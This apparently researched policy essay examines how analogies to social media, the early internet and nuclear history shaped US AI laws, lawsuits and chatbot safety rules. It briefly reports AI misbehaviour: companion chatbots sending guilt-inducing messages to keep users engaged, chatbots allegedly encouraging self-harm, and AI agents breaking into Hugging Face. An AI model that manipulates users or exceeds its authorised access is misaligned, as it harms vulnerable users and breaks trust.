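A company can win in court even without immunity. The Georgia radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025 without needing Section 230, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had not believed the story.

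Section 230 also complicates the senators' account. Durbin said that Congress had absolved the industry "for a period of time as it came into being", but the law has no expiry date. Congress also didn't wait to see what social media would do, since it passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed. That early law turned out to be permissive and very hard to change, so acting early helps only if the first law is a good one.

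### The opposite lesson from the 1990s

Opponents of early AI laws see the same decades as a success. Congress wrote into Section 230 that it wanted an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". In 1997 the Clinton administration argued in a policy paper on electronic commerce that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. The next year Congress stopped states from introducing new taxes on internet access. American companies went on to dominate search, online shopping and social media.

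People who use this comparison warn that nervous legislators will cripple a young industry and hand the lead to another country. They want to keep rules few and national, and to wait for evidence of harm. They blame European regulators and state legislatures. Cruz made the argument in May 2025, when he promised a bill modelled on how Congress and President Clinton had treated the early internet. The bill would let AI companies apply for relief from regulations. Londono (2026) makes a milder case in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono accepts that some regulation is coming and wants it to address core concerns with a light touch.

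The light-touch argument has serious academic support. The law professor Anupam Chander has argued that American reforms of copyright and liability law do much to explain Silicon Valley's success, because companies elsewhere faced greater legal risks for what their users did. But the United States also had a huge single market, plentiful venture capital, strong universities and a network that the government had paid to develop. In 2000 the European Union gave websites similar but weaker protection, which made them liable once they knew about illegal content, yet no company comparable to Google emerged there.

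China shows that large internet companies can develop without light regulation. Its government censored the internet heavily, yet the country still produced Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Blocking foreign competitors helped these companies, so their success doesn't show that strict rules are good for business.

The two readings of the 1990s are largely compatible, because the same permissive law could have helped American companies grow and let them neglect the harm they did. People who cite the period as a success mostly judge it by how the companies did, while those who cite it as a failure judge it by the effects on users. A legislator who takes both readings seriously would want to know which rules prevent the most harm with the least lost innovation, but neither reading shows this.

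### The fight over blocking state AI laws

In 2025 the two lessons came into conflict in a dispute about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. States had begun to regulate AI while Congress debated. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies couldn't comply with fifty sets of rules, and some cited the 1998 ban on internet taxes as a precedent.

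Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where he tied the ban to federal money for broadband. He then agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn backed out within about a day. She said the provision could let big technology companies keep exploiting children, and that states had to be free to act until Congress passed its own laws on online safety and privacy.

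On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The ban had more support than the margin reflects, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected to the ban, largely because they didn't want the federal government to take their powers. But Blackburn's reasons came directly from the history of social media, and her change of mind ended the compromise, so the analogy probably had some effect on the result.

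An attempt to put a similar ban into a defence bill failed that autumn. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't override state laws, so Trump also asked for proposals for a federal law that would.

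In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. The ban was much shorter than in the 2025 proposal, and unlike that proposal, the draft offered the states some federal rules in return. It would also have written some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

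By September, AI incidents were pushing senators towards a law more than history was. Cruz was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. People familiar with the talks said Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Congress still did nothing significant before the elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only plausible measure was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs.

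The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) presents the result as support for AI guardrails that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver. Trahan reads a lot into the result. Hashim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but expects the result to decide what happens to AI. He forecasts a federal law in early 2027 with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower limits on the states.

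On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives. Trump therefore still has a lot of influence over the law's contents, and Londono uses this to argue for a light touch.

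Federal proposals have already become more accommodating of state laws. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills or drafts on advanced AI, including a revised bill from Trahan, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, much as Graham had wanted in 2023, and none would override stronger state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive even if Congress adopts a federal standard.

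### Why Congress didn't regulate social media

The senators' analogy assumes that Congress failed on social media because it acted too late. But Congress has considered many social media and privacy bills over twenty years. If it failed for other reasons, starting early on AI may not help much.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Make schools and libraries with federal internet subsidies block children's access to social networks | The House passed it 410 to 15, and the Senate never voted |
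| 2017 | Make platforms disclose who pays for political advertisements | Its supporters added it to larger election bills, which died in the Senate |
| 2018 | Remove immunity from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking | Became law |
| 2022 | Create national privacy rights | A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted |
| 2024 | Make platforms take reasonable care to protect children | The Senate passed it 91 to 3, and the House never voted |
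| 2025 | Make platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Became law |

Congress later failed to regulate social media even though it knew about the harms. By 2018 it had learned about Russian interference on Facebook and about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2021 it also received internal documents from a whistleblower. Ninety-one senators voted for the children's safety bill, but it didn't become law.

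Lobbying is part of the explanation. Meta alone spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Sanders and Schneier say that the largest technology companies use their wealth to block any law that would limit their power, a claim in tension with their hope that it isn't too late to regulate AI. Google, Microsoft and Meta were already rich and well connected when ChatGPT appeared, so the AI industry was never too small to lobby. By the 2026 elections, AI companies and investors were also funding campaign groups, although Hashim reports that these groups did badly and that groups favouring safety won most of their races.

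Free-speech law has blocked some measures that lobbying failed to stop. The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997. Courts have since blocked several state laws on children's use of social media. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2024 children's bill because it thought platforms would remove lawful speech to be safe. Free-speech objections will also affect AI laws about what a chatbot may tell people. They should matter less for a law requiring companies to test whether a model can break into computers, because such a law is mostly about what the product can do.

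The parties also disagreed about what was wrong with social media. Democrats tended to think platforms removed too little false and hateful material, while Republicans tended to think they removed too much conservative opinion. Both could denounce Section 230 without agreeing on a replacement. AI divided the parties less in 2023, but by September 2026 their leaders in the House disagreed about whether Congress should act at all. The Democrat Hakeem Jeffries wanted immediate legislation, as McDaniel reports, while Speaker Johnson preferred self-restraint and warned that America would lose its edge over China if AI development halted. The dispute over whether federal law should override state law has also carried over to AI. The 2022 privacy bill failed partly because Californians objected that it would override their stronger state law.

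Congress's record on AI since 2023 is some evidence against the idea that its problem was a lack of foresight. Nine days after the hearing, Carlton and Neikrie (2023) wrote in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight* that it had united members of both parties in a sense of urgency. The senators knew the social media precedent and had a remedy in mind, and the head of a leading company was asking them to require licences. Three and a half years later, Congress had still not created a licensing agency.

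Harris and Raskin's point about entanglement is a partial answer. If lobbying grows with an industry, it is a reason to legislate early as well as an obstacle to doing so. A company with a billion users and many investors will fight regulation harder than one with a new product. This is plausible, and Altman did become more selective about regulation as OpenAI grew. But it supports early legislation only if legislators can act before the lobbying becomes strong, and with AI they probably never had much chance to.

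The two bills in the table that became law were narrow. One dealt with sex trafficking and the other with intimate images, and very few legislators wanted to be seen defending either. A bill on a single, plainly dangerous use of AI might therefore pass more easily than a general licensing system.

### What people knew in 2006 and in 2023

When the House voted on social networks in July 2006, its members mainly feared that strangers would use MySpace to find children. Facebook introduced News Feed, its continuous stream of friends' activity, six weeks later and the "like" button in 2009. In mid-2006, the practice of ranking posts to keep people scrolling, which Harris and Raskin blame for most of the damage, hardly existed. A law passed that summer would have addressed the real danger of strangers finding children online but missed the other harms.

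When Congress first took up AI, people knew much more about its possible dangers than they had about social media's at the same stage. Marketplace's *What do generative AI and social media have in common* quotes Sanders agreeing that AI met more scepticism at the start than social media, many of whose harms were harder to imagine at the time. AI's makers were also giving warnings, and some had asked for licensing, which nobody from MySpace had done.

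But a legislator can't tell from a long list of warnings which ones to act on. Several senators worried most about elections. Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling station, and it wrote one directing voters to an invented address. In the 2024 elections, researchers found plenty of AI fakes but little evidence that they had changed any results. Marcus worried about AutoGPT, a program that let AI use the internet and write code with little supervision. He wanted an outside agency to check such products for cybersecurity risks before their release. His warning received less attention at the hearing, but it looks much more justified since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

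The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. Legislators who cite social media tend to focus on the difficulty of acting late, not the uncertainty of acting early. Congress could address both by passing early rules that expire, so that it has to look at the evidence again. Section 230 had no expiration date. An expiration date is no guarantee, though. The 1998 ban on internet access taxes was supposed to last three years, but Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016.

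## Children's chatbots and the social media lawsuits

Congress passed few laws on social media, so families, school districts and state governments sued the companies. They have since used many of the same arguments against the makers of chatbots, particularly companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character.

### Suing over the design

Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts, so the plaintiffs treat the platform itself as a defective product. They argue that the company owed its young users reasonable care, and that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay encouraged compulsive use and helped cause the harm, regardless of what the posts contained.

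*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) set an important precedent. The parents of two young people who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a former Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, arguing that it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. Snap had built the filter itself, so the parents could hold it responsible for the design without treating it as the publisher of anyone's post.

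Social media feeds are a harder case than the speed filter. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, ruled on the young plaintiffs' claims feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak age checks and poor parental controls, but held that Section 230 blocked those about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits. A state judge in Los Angeles let similar claims proceed more broadly.

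Defendants say that design and content can't really be separated, and they have a point, since infinite scroll holds people's attention only if the content interests them. At the first trial in Los Angeles, the companies repeatedly objected that the plaintiff's lawyers were straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Some of Meta's harshest critics are uneasy too. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns readers to think about what they are cheering for.

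### The 2026 trials

The plaintiff in that trial was a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her suit accused Meta and YouTube of negligence and of failing to warn users about the risks. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that the companies' negligence had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

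Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube wasn't a social media site (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. By mid-July, both companies were appealing (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

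| Case | Result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles, March | $6 million verdict | Both companies appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta over child safety, March | $375 million verdict | Meta said it would appeal |
| States and territories against Meta, August | Settlements of up to about $18 billion | Main agreement announced subject to court approval |
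| Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles, autumn | All four companies settled | No verdict |

Meta's share of Kaley's award was $4.2 million, which the company earned about every 11 minutes in 2025. But thousands of similar cases are waiting, and 3,000 awards the size of Kaley's full award would cost $18 billion. This potential cost helps explain why the companies have settled so often since. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with every company. Snap, the last defendant in the autumn trial, settled on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

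In October, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned privacy and hate speech, so it does not support the argument about addictive design.

### What Meta agreed to change

The states' settlement with Meta came eight days into a federal trial in Oakland. Up to $17.1 billion would go to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. The states would receive the money over ten years, so annual payments under the main settlement would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

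The changes to the product may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6am, no notifications during school hours, and a feed that doesn't use personal data to choose posts. Only a parent could lift the time limit or the night block. The Illinois Attorney General also lists compulsory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that young plaintiffs couldn't demand default time limits, among other measures, so the states have negotiated something that individual users might not have won.

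According to News From The States, Meta will withhold 30% of the money in the deal, about $5.3 billion, unless TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable protections, including a one-hour limit. This gives the states a strong reason to pursue the other two companies and protects Meta from losing teenagers to an app with no limits.

The settlement leaves the legal argument unresolved. Meta admits no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the deal entrenches age checks and will leave young people with less access to information and less freedom to speak (CyberInsider).

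### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first prominent attempt to apply this approach to a chatbot. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14, after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024, she filed suit in Florida against the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders. Like the social media lawsuits, her complaint alleged weak protection for minors and features meant to keep them engaged. It also alleged that the chatbot presented itself as a person and a romantic partner.

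Character.AI's lawyers argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in the conversations, a distinction very close to the one courts had drawn for social media.

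Garcia's case never reached a jury. Character.AI agreed to settle it and four other lawsuits in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The ruling is a weak precedent because it came from a single trial judge on an early motion, but it gave later plaintiffs a starting point.

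The chatbot and social media cases involve some of the same lawyers and state officials, as well as the same argument. The Social Media Victims Law Center, originally set up to represent people harmed by social media, represents several of the families who sued Character.AI. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, joined the Meta settlement in August and intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy in October.

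Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 13 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)), but it also competed with much larger companies, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. The next day Oregon and other states asked for protections for children and consumers in the bankruptcy (Nguyen's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026)). Skrmetti said that companies couldn't use bankruptcy to escape their responsibilities, and pointed out that Character.AI held deeply personal conversations from millions of users (Tennessee Attorney General).

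Character.AI's bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits, because a small company may have too little money to compensate the people it has hurt and may close before it changes its product. Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and says it will close the platform if it can't find a buyer. Meta, by contrast, can pay billions of dollars and stay in business to carry out a ten-year agreement.

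### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They blamed design choices that they said encouraged dependence on ChatGPT, including its memory of earlier conversations and its tendency to agree with users. OpenAI replied that Raine had misused the product and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

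More lawsuits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

In a Florida case, the alleged harm was to someone other than the user. A woman claims ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Social media precedents are little help here, because the case is closer to those about when a therapist must report a dangerous patient.

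So far the chatbot suits have produced settlements and preliminary rulings but apparently no jury verdict. Plaintiffs have an advantage over Kaley because they often have a transcript, which lets them show the jury exactly what the product wrote to the user. A social media plaintiff has to separate the effect of a feed from that of thousands of posts by other people. But chatbot plaintiffs still have to prove that the conversation made a difference to somebody who may already have been in great distress.

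### California's SB 243 and later laws

California passed the first broad state law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, said that technology companies were "incentivized to capture young people's attention". When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, he named "chatbots and social media" together as technologies that could endanger children without guardrails.

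The law took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to do the following:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- publish and follow a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

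Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The break reminder comes from the debate over social media. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 56, which will require social media platforms to show minors a health warning, including after three hours of use. In 2023 the US surgeon general cited a study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of poor mental health. That may be where the number came from, though nobody has shown that three hours is a meaningful threshold for chatbot conversations. The three-hour interval also looks lax compared with Meta's settlement, which requires the first pause after 15 minutes.

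An early version of SB 243 borrowed more from criticism of social media. It would have stopped chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that critics of social media compare to slot machines. Legislators removed that provision before the final vote. The suicide procedure owes more to the chatbot cases, since it was written for a product that can detect what a user is telling it and respond.

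Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought it might amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots. In spring 2026, Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws that take effect in 2027. Both go beyond SB 243 by restricting the techniques operators can use to keep minors talking. Australia, which had barred under-16s from the main social media platforms in December 2025, brought in rules in March 2026 that require age checks for chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm content.

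The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, make companies verify users' ages, and require reminders every 30 minutes that a chatbot isn't human. Companies could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 if their chatbots solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide. Blumenthal said Big Tech had "betrayed any claim" that it should be trusted to do the right thing on its own.

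The GUARD Act's age check has a clear precedent in the MATURE Act, which Hawley proposed in 2023 and which would have barred under-16s from social media and made platforms check government identification. Congress didn't pass that bill, and had not passed the GUARD Act by the November 2026 elections. Lawmakers introduced more bills on chatbot safeguards for minors around 4 July, but Constantin thought in *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (2026) that almost none of that month's AI bills were likely to pass.

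### Where the comparison fits

Companies can build both social media and chatbots to hold users' attention, and there is direct evidence that some chatbots do this. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 occasions when users said goodbye to popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Like autoplay on social media, these messages prolong use, and a design rule could address them directly.

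The differences come from what the user engages with. A social media feed shows a teenager other people, how popular they are and what they think of the teenager, while a chatbot writes the words itself, usually for one user.

| Remedy for social media | Would it work for chatbots? |
|---|---|
| Age checks | Yes, with the same costs to privacy |
| A duty to design the product with reasonable care | Yes, and it can cover what the chatbot writes |
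| Limits on notifications | Yes, for chatbots that message users first |
| Daily time limits | Partly, since a short conversation can be dangerous |
| A feed that isn't personalised | No feed to change, though users could turn off the chatbot's memory |
| Hidden "like" counts | No equivalent |
| Removing harmful posts | No post to remove, so the developer has to prevent the reply |

Age checks are the easiest social media measure to apply to chatbots, but blocking a teenager from a general chatbot could also take away help with homework, which blocking Instagram would not. A law therefore has to distinguish companions from assistants, and many products are both. SB 243 avoids some of this difficulty by applying its protections for minors only to users the operator knows are minors, but this gives companies little reason to check users' ages.

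A general duty of care also carries over to chatbots, although the distinction between design and content becomes less useful. If a chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself, the reply is the harmful content, and the design is the training and safeguards that made it likely. Courts that separate the two may exclude the most important evidence, but if they don't, companies will have a stronger argument that the case is about speech.

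One of the main reasons for regulating social media use for all teenagers together also doesn't apply to chatbots. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a trap because a child who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay. Children can also switch between chatbots more easily than between social media platforms, which makes an agreement with one chatbot company less effective.

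### The dispute over social media and mental health

The analogy assumes that social media did serious harm. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt blames smartphones, social media and a loss of free play for a decline in young people's mental health that began in the early 2010s. In American surveys, the share of adolescents who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. Haidt wants children to stay off social media until they are 16.

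Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She thinks that teenagers with existing problems may use social media more, and that Haidt gives too little weight to causes such as poverty, discrimination and violence.

The two sides disagree mainly about what the numbers mean. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his collaborators object that this combines social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. They put the correlation between social media and poor mental health among girls at up to about 0.2. Even a correlation of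 0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation, and it can't show which caused which.

Experiments have also found small effects. Before the 2020 American election, researchers paid adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who had stopped for only one week. Haidt would reply that paying individuals to quit doesn't show what happens when everyone's friends quit too.

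Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) partly answered that objection by comparing American colleges that had Facebook with those still waiting for it during its rollout between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise a depression rate of 8% to about 9.3%. That would mean many more cases in a large population, but only about a tenth of the rise in depression between 2010 and 2021. Early Facebook had no "like" button or endless video, so today's platforms may do more damage, and younger users may be more vulnerable than college students.

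Odgers therefore has the stronger case that no one has proved social media caused most of the decline. Kaley's jury could still have been right, because it had to decide whether two products had harmed one heavy user, and products with a small average effect can seriously harm a minority of users. The average matters more to a legislator choosing an age limit for everyone.

### The evidence on chatbots

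Research on chatbots is newer and its results are mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They followed some participants for a week, which is too short to show whether people start replacing their friends with chatbots.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The experiment also had no group that went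 without a chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the design itself. In experiments with more than 3,500 adults, they varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship. After a month, they found no clear benefit to participants' mental health, but signs of attachment had grown. These results support laws that target relationship-seeking behaviour more than they support a timer.

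All three studies tested adults, but the laws and most of the prominent lawsuits concern children. Legislators are extrapolating both from social media to chatbots and from adults to teenagers.

The case for suicide-response procedures depends less on this research. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, but a company with that many users at risk needs a safe way to respond to them even if its product isn't addictive.

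## Which analogies shaped decisions and which justified them

The fight over social media did much to shape the lawsuits and laws aimed at chatbots. The influence of the nuclear, Manhattan Project and Asilomar analogies is harder to trace, partly because people used them for such different purposes.

| Case | What was at stake | Remedy | Who was to blame | Main structural mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
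| Manhattan Project for AGI | China getting AGI first | Federal contracts and money for a race | China and American complacency | AGI has no agreed definition, and private money is already plentiful |
| Genesis Mission | Global technology dominance | AI for science at the national laboratories | Unnamed rivals | Hundreds of separate problems and no single end point |
| IAEA for AI | Extinction or loss of control | International inspection | Nobody in OpenAI's version, companies in Guterres's | Inspectors would have to start with the leading powers |
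| Chips as uranium | Dangerous AI spreading, or America losing its lead | Export licences and caps | China and middlemen | Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed |
| Deterrence and arms treaties | One country's monopoly, or a war to prevent it | Threats of sabotage, mutual limits, incident channels | Whoever seeks dominance | Sabotage comes before the harm, and the red line is hard to see |
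| Atomic scientists | A catastrophe the builders foresaw | Refusal to work, or outside approval of releases | The scientists, or officials who ignored them | Executives control the technology and sell it |
| Asilomar | Accidents in the developers' own work | A voluntary pause and graded safeguards | Developers who won't hold back | Rival companies with private money, not one public funder |
| Regulating early | A product reaching everyone before the rules do | Licences, testing and liability | Companies and Congress | Congress failed on social media for reasons besides lateness |
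| Children's chatbots | Compulsive use and self-harm | Liability for design, age checks, break reminders | Companies | The chatbot writes the harmful words itself |

Six of the nine cases draw on nuclear history, but they support conflicting policies. People who think of the Manhattan Project, which began in 1942, want to build quickly. Those who think of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, want inspectors, and those who think of the 1972 US-Soviet arms control agreements want both sides to accept limits. So when a politician compares AI with nuclear weapons, the comparison alone doesn't show much about which policy they favour.

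Who gets blamed is more informative. American AI companies usually get money, contracts or protection when a foreign rival is blamed, and they face restrictions when they are blamed themselves. Export controls are an exception to the first pattern because they reduce chipmakers' sales.

### Applying the five tests

Looking at whether policymakers used an analogy in private is usually one of the better ways to tell if it shaped their decisions, but there is almost no evidence of this kind for AI policy. Khong could read declassified minutes and Johnson's own notes, but the public can't request most of a president's papers until five years after he leaves office. Requests can begin in January 2030 for President Biden's papers, and in January 2034 for those from Trump's second term if he completes it.

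In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The private email emerged from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed AI first. He had no public to persuade yet, so he probably meant the comparison, although he was also courting a backer. But unlike the Manhattan Project, the non-profit he suggested would develop technology that belonged to the world.

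The other four tests (timing, copied details, reactions to contrary evidence, and interests) give clearer results for some cases than for others.

Lawsuits and legislation over children's use of chatbots provide the best evidence that an analogy shaped decisions. The chatbot lawsuits borrowed their theory of defective design from earlier social media lawsuits. California's break reminder and the GUARD Act's age checks also have close counterparts in social media bills. Legislators adapted these measures to chatbots, but they probably took the three-hour interval between reminders from the social media debate. Legislators and plaintiffs' lawyers had reasons to act without any analogy, since protecting children is popular and lawsuits can earn fees, but those reasons don't explain the form that the laws and lawsuits took.

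The broader argument from social media, that AI should be regulated early, has had mixed results. It probably helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in July 2025, although Senator Marsha Blackburn, who ended the compromise by changing her mind, also objected because her state, Tennessee, protects musicians' voices from AI imitation. The bill to deny AI companies immunity under Section 230 also drew on a specific part of the comparison, since it tried to avoid repeating a mistake made with the internet. But the comparison did not produce the licensing agency that senators wanted in 2023. Senators have also mostly kept to the lesson that Congress acted too late on social media, despite evidence that it failed for other reasons too.

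**Asilomar** influenced AI policy less than biological safety rules did. Anthropic based its safety levels on the practice in biology laboratories of matching precautions to danger. When it weakened its promise to pause, it said that competitors would carry on. That is a real difference from the 1974 pause, but commercial pressure would explain the change equally well. The 2017 Asilomar AI principles copied little from the original conference beyond its setting and style, and the 2023 pause letter relied on other precedents.

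The timing strongly suggests that the Manhattan Project analogy justified the **Genesis Mission** rather than shaped it. The Energy Department had proposed a similar programme under Biden in 2024, and Trump's version copied hardly anything specific to the Manhattan Project. The department's wish to use its laboratories and supercomputers for AI is enough to explain the programme.

The commission's call for a race to AGI is a slightly weaker example of the same thing. The comparison was there from the beginning, so it could have shaped the proposal, and the request for priority in defence orders has a wartime precedent. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner behind the proposal, kept the same remedy when the argument for it changed from evidence of a Chinese race to the possibility of a surprise.

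Talk of a race has also supported nearly opposite policies. The commission used it to ask for a large government programme. Senator Ted Cruz used it to argue that America should "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that the race story is a political tool against regulation at home and binding agreements abroad. Companies use it too. Transformer reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Wang co-wrote the paper warning that a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage. The same comparison has supported a larger government role, less regulation and a warning against racing, so it probably doesn't determine which of these positions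 people take.

The **IAEA for AI** analogy has guided the design of proposals, but governments have not adopted any of them. Altman revised his version in response to some of the criticism, emphasising speed and offering members access to the technology. Demis Hassabis switched to a financial regulator as his model. These changes suggest both men cared about how the institution would work, though an American standards body was also more likely to win support in Washington. OpenAI's interest in a distant regulator explains its 2023 proposal about as well as the nuclear precedent does.

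The timing counts at least partly against the idea that the **chips as uranium** analogy shaped US decisions. The United States began restricting chip exports in October 2022, and the detailed papers by Sastry and colleagues and by O'Keefe appeared in 2024. The papers could still have influenced the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but most of its details came from ordinary export law. Officials' discussions are not public, so an indirect influence remains possible.

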